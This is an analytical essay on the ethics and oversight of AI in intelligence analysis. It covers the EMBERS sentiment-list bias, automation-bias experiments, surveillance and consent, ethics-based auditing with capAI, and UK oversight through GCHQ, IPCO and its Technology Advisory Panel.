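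These requirements suit language models, because an analyst can check a citation without knowing the model's parameters. They help less with a bare risk score, which has no passage to look up. McMahon also wants ICD 203 to state that analysts using generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment". That would make clear who is responsible, but a rule can't ensure that the judgement is independent.

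### EMBERS and its word list

Blanchard and Taddeo's main example of bias is EMBERS, a forecasting system funded by the US intelligence community's research agency. They rely on an analysis by Heather Roff from 2020. The fault is easiest to see by following the data through the system:

1. EMBERS took in public data to forecast events such as unrest, elections and disease outbreaks. Bellaby lists tweets, news feeds, satellite weather data and restaurant cancellations among its sources.
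2. One component gave each piece of text a score for sentiment.
3. The scores came from Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), a list from the 1990s. Its compilers had asked US college students to record their emotional response to each word by choosing from a set of emoji-like faces.
4. The developers used EMBERS in Latin America, which meant applying the American students' reactions to translated words.
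5. The sentiment scores then fed into forecasts about whole populations.

A translated word can keep its meaning but lose its emotional force. To take an invented example, "strike" may make an American student think of baseball and a Bolivian miner think of a month without pay. The students were also an unusual group, and "graduate" and "diploma" were among their highest-scoring words. Roff also found gender bias in the list, which had more words for women than for men, and the words for women were mostly pejorative.

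In Roff's view, the developers' central failure was not asking whether the list suited their purpose. Blanchard and Taddeo give no figure for how much the list distorted the forecasts, so the case is better evidence of careless design than of harm. It also raises a problem for their confidence in interpretable models. A list of words and scores is about as interpretable as software gets, and anyone could have read it, but inspecting a model is useful only if the person doing it knows the subject.

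### Checking the data

Blanchard and Taddeo's recommendation for bias is to "check your data". They say analysts should have access to the relevant dataset and enough technical skill to see whether it contains protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, and how the AI handles them. Agencies should also run their systems on synthetic (artificial) data, and the teams that check the data should be demographically diverse.

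A Spanish speaker from the region might well have spotted the EMBERS problem in an afternoon. But Blanchard and Taddeo place this recommendation at the analysis step, when an agency may already have bought and installed the system. Somebody should have checked the word list when the developers chose it. Analysts may also struggle to get access to training data. Fischer and colleagues note that trade secrecy can protect algorithms that public bodies use, and a supplier may be just as unwilling to share its data. Even with access, no analyst could read all the training data for a large language model.

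Checking a dataset only for protected characteristics will also miss proxies. A dataset with no column for race may still contain postcodes, which can reveal much the same information.

Synthetic data are more useful for testing than for removing bias. A tester can create two records that are identical except for a person's apparent ethnicity and see whether the score changes. Training a model on synthetic records is riskier, because whoever generates them must decide what an ordinary person's record looks like. If they copy the patterns in real data, they may copy the bias too.

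Vogel and colleagues want analysts to have some form of redress when managers unfairly blame them for an algorithm's bias, a protection that the advice to "check your data" doesn't offer. This seems fair if the analyst had no say in choosing the software.

### Harm from labels

Bellaby argues that better data would not solve the whole problem. To process information about people, a system has to turn it into numbers and attach labels. That is fairly harmless for an address or an age, but race, gender and political attitudes are more fluid, and people dispute their boundaries. A label such as "threat" or "non-threat" also carries assumptions. Officials may then treat someone with that label as a typical member of the category, and the person may start to behave as others expect.

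This is persuasive about labels that claim to reveal someone's character or loyalties, but much less so about labels an analyst can check, such as "speaks Arabic" or "missile launcher". Human analysts often put people in crude categories too. The stronger objection to AI is that it can apply a bad category to millions of people at once, and other agencies can then copy the label without learning how weak its basis was.

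Bellaby also warns of feedback loops, which persist even when the data become less biased. If two districts have the same number of offenders but police put 80% of their patrols in one, they will find about 80% of their cases there. Even though every record is accurate, a model trained on these records will direct patrols back to the same district. This is a problem with sampling more than with labels, and police could partly correct it by assigning some patrols at random and comparing the results. An intelligence agency would find this harder to justify, because random checks mean intruding on people it has no reason to suspect.

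### Accepting and ignoring the machine's advice

All these safeguards depend on analysts checking the output, so automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, could defeat them. Blanchard and Taddeo set the subject aside in their ninth footnote as "not immediately relevant", yet in their section on bias they promise to cover "bias in hybrid teams" (teams of people and machines). They then offer little more than a warning against holding analysts responsible for systems whose biases they don't understand.

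*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias in a military setting by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China, Russia and the UK. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

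People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. These figures count any change of answer, including sensible changes after correct advice, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, which is not quite the same as automation bias.

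Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguished good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

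| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, so the cadets' greater skill at the task probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Their training may have helped, but the experiment can't show that, and the public took the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT became widely familiar. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, which is encouraging because it suggests that people can use information about a tool's reliability.

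The last row may not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. They say they looked at cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their 516 trials seem to include almost every round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. Many of the supposed rejections may be cases where cadets were right the first time and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

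Neither experiment tested working intelligence analysts, who usually have longer than ten seconds and can consult other sources. Dstl warns in its guidance that moving AI from clean laboratory conditions to messy real use isn't easy. The experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, where people miss something because the machine raised no alert, as happened in the missile-site search. Better software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

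Blanchard and Taddeo's review also describes the opposite failure, using an example from Mitchell and colleagues. A US federal agency ran a pilot in which AI generated leads for its investigators. The investigators were already producing their own leads and didn't have time to follow both sets, so they preferred their own and rarely used the AI's.

Without knowing how often each kind of lead proved correct, nobody can tell whether this wasted good leads or made sensible use of limited time. A Deloitte article on AI and intelligence analysis cites surveys in which nearly half of companies had not measured how AI was affecting their workers. Professional pride may also play a part, since Fischer and colleagues report that analysts sometimes see such software as a competitor.

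An agency that worries only about automation bias could easily make disuse worse. If managers repeatedly warn staff that a tool is unreliable, staff may stop opening its results. Managers would do better to tell staff how often the tool has been right on similar tasks, and to follow up a sample of the leads staff ignored.

### What shared platforms leave out

AI also supports platforms that pass information between agencies. The US commission on the September 11 attacks found that better integration between agencies would have made vital information easier to obtain and might have prevented the attacks. But the analysts whom Vogel and colleagues interviewed had reservations about sharing, including some about the quality of the analysis.

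Much of what an analyst knows about a report is tacit and never written down. An officer might mention over the phone that a source is honest but tends to exaggerate when money is short. If the report reaches another agency through a platform, the warning may not go with it. The officer may also have good reason to keep the remark off the system, because it could help someone identify the source.

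Vogel and colleagues also worried that platforms would favour structured, quantitative data over reports from human sources and direct observation. Language models have weakened this objection since 2021 because they can process ordinary prose, but they still can't use a conversation that nobody recorded. A platform may therefore give analysts so many documents that they wrongly assume nothing is missing.

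Early drafts create a different problem, because analysts often add first guesses to a report while still working on it. If the draft circulates before anyone has vetted it, a reader elsewhere may mistake a guess for a finding. An AI summary could make this worse by leaving out signs that the guess is tentative. Blanchard and Taddeo propose making organisations "AI-ready" by giving agencies similar training and protocols and giving analysts control over what they share. That control seems the most useful part, since an analyst could hold back a draft until it was fit for others to read.

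## Who decides, checks and answers for the use of AI

An agency could train its analysts well, check its data carefully and still use AI for something a democratic state shouldn't do. Blanchard and Taddeo discuss this under "political security", a term from Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The term roughly means that people can take part in politics without the state watching and controlling them.

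### Cheaper surveillance and public consent

Many authoritarian governments already collect plenty of data about their citizens, but they need staff to turn it into intelligence. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to reduce the cost of this work. Software could analyse who contacts whom to find the likely leaders of an opposition group, or choose the few video clips an officer should watch. Suppose each person has one file and 1,000 officers can each review 20 files a day, or 20,000 in total. If software screens all the files first and passes on one in a hundred, the same officers can cover two million people a day.

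The software would also flag many innocent people, for the same reason that screening a whole population for terrorists does. This matters to a government that has to justify arrests in court, but it may not bother one that mainly wants people to be afraid. A large staff is also a check on a government, because officers can refuse orders or leak documents, and AI weakens that check.

Blanchard and Taddeo's main example is China. They cite reports that the government uses facial recognition to find wanted people at public events and to identify ethnic minorities, and that Huawei filed patents for identifying Uighurs in public places. The patents show that Huawei considered this use, but not that the police adopted it. The argument about cost applies best to poorer authoritarian states, since China could already afford extensive surveillance. The review has no example from a poorer one.

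Blanchard and Taddeo worry about whether the public in a democracy has consented to what an institution does if the institution can't explain how AI contributes to its decisions. They take this question from a 2018 House of Lords report and think it matters especially in the UK, where the police are supposed to operate by public consent.

This makes consent depend too much on the model. A voter can have a sensible opinion about phone tapping without knowing how to tap a phone. Voters need to know what the agency uses an AI system for, how often it is wrong and who is responsible for it. An agency could publish the error rate of a black-box model, and making a model interpretable does nothing for public consent if the agency keeps it secret. General support for the agencies isn't enough for consent either. Computer Weekly reports that only one in ten people in the Turing survey supported the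 use of predictive tools by national security agencies.

Blanchard and Taddeo want democratic institutions to set limits on augmented intelligence analysis, and they call the draft EU AI Act "a great example" because it "forbids uses of AI for facial recognition". The draft's ban was narrower than that. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022), a guide Taddeo co-wrote on complying with the draft, describes a ban on real-time biometric systems with a few exceptions, such as for law enforcement.

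The EU's 2024 AI Act is an even worse example. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, while the 2021 draft had excluded only military ones. Because of the word "exclusively", a system that the police also use for ordinary crime can still fall under the Act, but a tool that only an intelligence agency uses for national security does not. The Act shows that a democracy can restrict surveillance by its police and still leave out its intelligence agencies.

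### Justified uses and an independent body

Blanchard and Taddeo first propose that an agency should have to justify its decision to use AI before adopting it. It should also have to justify a decision not to use AI, because without a useful tool it may miss threats. The choice should be reversible if the system turns out to violate rights excessively. They place this safeguard at the direction step of the intelligence cycle, so that using AI is never the default.

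An independent body would then assess the agency's cost-benefit analysis. Its assessments would stay confidential, but the body's identity would be public. It would share accountability with the agencies when they misused or overused AI. After consulting the agencies about what they could disclose, it would explain to the public how agencies use AI and what a given system could mean for democratic rights and civil liberties.

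The shared accountability is the most doubtful part. Because the body will take some of the blame if a system goes wrong, it has a good reason to reject weak proposals, but once it has approved a system, it also has a reason to play down any failure. It would be safer for one body to approve systems and another to investigate complaints about them.

Reversing a decision may also be harder than Blanchard and Taddeo suggest. If an agency replaces its translators with software and later finds it unreliable, it can't quickly get the translators back. A credible plan for reversal would have to include keeping enough people who can do the work without AI.

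### Ethics-based auditing

Approving an AI system at the start can't cover everything it does later. Blanchard and Taddeo point out that a system that learns may behave in ways nobody foresaw, whether it is working as designed, contains an error or has been tampered with by an outsider. They therefore recommend ethics-based auditing, which means checking the system, the decisions around it and the organisation using it against stated ethical principles.

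The agency first has to write principles specific enough for someone to recognise a violation. Blanchard and Taddeo's example is that analysts should have adequate training and the opportunity to question the AI's output and consider alternatives. An auditor could check this using training records and data on how often analysts overrule the system, but could not check a principle such as "respect human dignity" in this way. When an auditor finds a breach, the next step is to establish at what stage it happened and why. The cause might be poor training, an opaque model or vague criteria for which data are relevant.

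Blanchard and Taddeo turn to *capAI* (2022) for the procedure. Its internal protocol has 40 items, which staff complete in order, often with supporting evidence. They write that it has six stages but name only five, which is the correct number for the original version of March 2022.

| Stage | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | Written objectives for the application |
| Development | 11 | A check that the data are representative and relevant |
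| Evaluation | 11 | Tests on extreme values and protected characteristics |
| Operation | 7 | A plan for handling changes in the data and decline in the model |
| Retirement | 2 | An assessment of the risks of shutting the system down |

Each item is assigned to one of four people. The project manager, who leads development or procurement, has 15. The product owner, who is responsible for the system's performance, has 12. The top manager responsible for AI has seven, and the data scientist in charge of the technical work has six. If something goes wrong, the agency should be able to find out who confirmed that the relevant check was done.

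The protocol would probably have helped with EMBERS, a system that used American students' reactions to words to make forecasts about Latin America. The project manager would have had to state in writing that the word list was representative and relevant, but would also have had an interest in finishing the project. An outside auditor can use the protocol too, and an intelligence agency would need such an auditor for the answers to be very credible.

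Floridi and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for companies, and parts of it don't suit an intelligence agency. The analyst who relies on the output has none of the four roles. One item requires a complaints process for users of the system, but a passenger whom the software wrongly flags isn't a user. On an optional public scorecard, the organisation explains how it obtained consent to use the data, but an agency that intercepts messages has no such consent. None of the 40 items covers whether a simpler method would do the job, so an agency could complete the protocol for a system it didn't need.

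### AI-ready organisations

Blanchard and Taddeo's remaining recommendation is that analysts, teams and whole organisations assess whether they are ready to use AI in their daily work. The assessment should cover which technology they can rely on, how well each team understands it and what support is available. They also need procedures for finding mistakes quickly, establishing who is responsible and putting things right.

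Blanchard and Taddeo's advice is sensible but rather thin. They don't give a threshold below which a team should not use a tool, and a team that doesn't understand AI can't easily judge its own understanding. A practical test would be more convincing. Managers could plant known errors in a system's output and measure how many the team catches and how long it takes to correct them.

### GCHQ's own rules

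British agencies had begun making similar commitments before the review appeared. In February 2021, GCHQ published *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper on the ethics of AI that Blanchard and Taddeo cite. GCHQ said it was developing an ethical code of practice for its software developers, AI training for staff at all levels and a procedure for referring novel or difficult uses to more senior people. It also promised a plan for each system's whole life, because a model that spotted malware well a few years ago may do it poorly today.

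On privacy, GCHQ says it assesses necessity and proportionality both when it considers using operational data to train or test AI and when it applies the software to operational data. AI's conclusions about individuals should form only part of the evidence, and GCHQ did not think AI could be trusted to act on them independently. It made an exception for cyber defence, where there is no time for someone to approve each of a firewall's responses.

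GCHQ also promised to explain publicly how and why it uses AI "while protecting our genuine secrets", and to take difficult decisions about when not to use it. These commitments are close to justified uses and AI readiness, but they are GCHQ's statements about itself, and many were plans. A commentary on about:intel, a site for debate about surveillance, welcomed the openness but said GCHQ's ethical approach was vague and that it needed a concrete one based on human rights.

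Since 2014, GCHQ has had an Ethics Counsellor, a senior civil servant who advises staff and informs its board of concerns. GCHQ also lists four outside bodies that scrutinise it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines its policy, spending and operations, and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees data protection. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who believe they are victims of unlawful surveillance. The fourth body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), comes closest to the one that Blanchard and Taddeo propose.

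### IPCO and its Technology Advisory Panel

IPCO authorises and inspects the use of investigatory powers by more than 600 public authorities, according to a ministerial statement of December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Its Judicial Commissioners can stop an operation by refusing to approve a warrant. In 2023, IPCO carried out more than 380 inspections, including 38 of intelligence agencies.

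Those inspection figures come from Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, a 2025 interview with Dame Muffy Calder, the computer scientist who chairs IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel. The panel advises the commissioners on technology, joins inspections and helps inspectors phrase technical questions. The panel makes no decisions, and its advice can't constrain a Judicial Commissioner (IPCO, 2025).

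The panel is also tiny, with six members each contracted for 20 days a year. The total of 120 days is about half of one full-time job, although Calder says she works more than her share. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024–25. The panel can legally require organisations to disclose documents and information, but it has never used this power, and Calder prefers to rely on trust.

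Three of the panel's members are academics and three come from the defence industry or the intelligence services, including at least two who had careers at GCHQ. Former insiders know what to ask, but critics think the panel is too close to the agencies. An overseer is also less independent if an agency can influence who works there. IPCO once tried to appoint Eric Kind, an expert on the Investigatory Powers Act who had worked with privacy groups, as head of investigations. It abandoned the appointment after MI5 objected, and a court later found that the Home Office had unfairly refused him security clearance.

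### The 2025 assessment aid

In April 2025 the panel published the Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a short list of questions for anyone who commissions, builds, tests or governs an AI model. It covers four stages:

1. At the concept stage, why is AI more appropriate than another automated method? Why is the past a good guide to future behaviour, and why wouldn't a system of fixed rules work?
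2. During development, could the team use less data, and does the model intrude more on some communities for reasons unrelated to its purpose?
3. In operation, can people understand and act on the results, or does the model produce too many for anyone to inspect?
4. In exploitation, when people or other systems use the results, does one model's output go straight into another without a person checking it?

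The concept questions fill a gap in *capAI*. A developer who wants to predict terrorist attacks would have to explain why a few past cases with no common profile are a good guide to the next one. A developer of speech transcription could answer easily, since nobody has managed to write fixed rules that cope with every accent. Another concept question, on the trade-off that Janjeva and colleagues raised, is whether more intrusion during training could lead to less in operation.

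The aid has no legal force, and is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality under the Investigatory Powers Act. The panel says there are no correct or incorrect answers and that some questions won't apply in every case. An agency could therefore answer all of them badly and still go ahead, provided it met its legal duties. IPCO has a separate AI policy, dated 26 March 2025, among its *Policy Documents*.

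The aid and the review both follow a system through its life and question whether AI is the right tool, but the aid does not mention Blanchard and Taddeo. Its only cited source is the 2023 framework for assessing intrusion, which Calder co-wrote.

### Duties that nobody performs

Comparing Blanchard and Taddeo's proposed body with IPCO and the panel reveals some gaps.

| Proposed duty | Who performs it in the UK |
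|---|---|
| Be independent and publicly identifiable | IPCO |
| Assess the case for using AI | Judicial Commissioners in part, when they consider warrants, with advice from the panel if they ask for it |
| Approve or reject an AI system as such | Nobody outside the agency |
| Share accountability for misuse | Nobody |
| Explain the use of AI to the public | GCHQ and IPCO, in general terms |
| Explain what a given system means for people's rights | Nobody, as a regular duty |

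When approving a warrant, a Judicial Commissioner may find that an agency has good reason to obtain a dataset without deciding whether the agency's model is accurate enough to search it. The same model may also serve many operations, so its overall effect is hard to judge by considering one warrant at a time. An assessment of each important system would fill this gap, and commissioners could consult it whenever the system came up.

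IPCO reports on failures, for example in the chapter on errors and breaches in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* (2025). Reporting an agency's mistake doesn't make IPCO share responsibility for it, which may be a good thing because shared accountability would create a conflict of interest.

The lack of public explanation is harder to defend. When Computer Weekly asked Calder how the agencies were using AI, she said the question was best put to them. The panel sends classified reports to ministers and publishes unclassified versions in IPCO's annual report. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, suggests that the panel publish more of its advice and the commissioners' responses, and that its members appear before the Intelligence and Security Committee, in private if necessary. Calder thinks this would add bureaucracy without any benefit. But people outside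 the system have little evidence on which to base the trust she asks for.

### Secrecy as an obstacle to oversight

Bellaby argued in 2024 that secrecy and AI together stop the usual forms of oversight from working. People outside an agency can't challenge a conclusion they don't know about, while those inside are cut off from other views and colleagues may treat their criticism as betrayal. A black-box model makes this worse because even a sceptical insider can't trace its reasoning and its output looks scientific. Bellaby concludes that existing guidelines are too vague and give agencies no usable procedure for handling these problems.

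The best reply in Blanchard and Taddeo's review is that an auditor needs access to a system, but the system doesn't have to be public. Their independent body could examine a secret system, keep its assessment confidential and still answer to the public for its work. Bellaby also accepts that agencies need some secrecy. An auditor can find some faults without following a model's computation, since tests on synthetic records can reveal bias.

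That answers much of the objection, but only if the agency is honest with the auditor. MI5 knew in 2015 and 2016 of serious problems with how it handled some of its data, but didn't tell IPCO. IPCO identified the deficiencies in 2018 with help from panel members, and in 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that MI5 had held millions of people's data unlawfully. The BBC reported in June 2025 that false information from MI5 had also led IPCO to turn a critical report about the handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent into a positive one, and IPCO said it had been "misled".

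Neither case was about AI, but the first shows that inspectors with technical help can discover what an agency has kept from them, although it took years. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International, one of the groups that took MI5 to the tribunal, concluded that overseers "must verify, not trust alone". For AI, overseers would have to run their own tests on the agency's systems and use the panel's disclosure power when answers are incomplete.

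Audits also don't give the people affected a chance to object. Anyone who believes they are a victim of unlawful surveillance can go to the tribunal, but someone whom a model has wrongly flagged may have no reason to suspect it. Bellaby proposes telling people afterwards how an agency has used their data. Agencies would reasonably refuse during an investigation, and sometimes long after, because a notice could reveal their methods or alert a suspect's friends. The proposal is most practical for people whom the agency has cleared after a false alarm with real consequences, such as repeated searches at airports.
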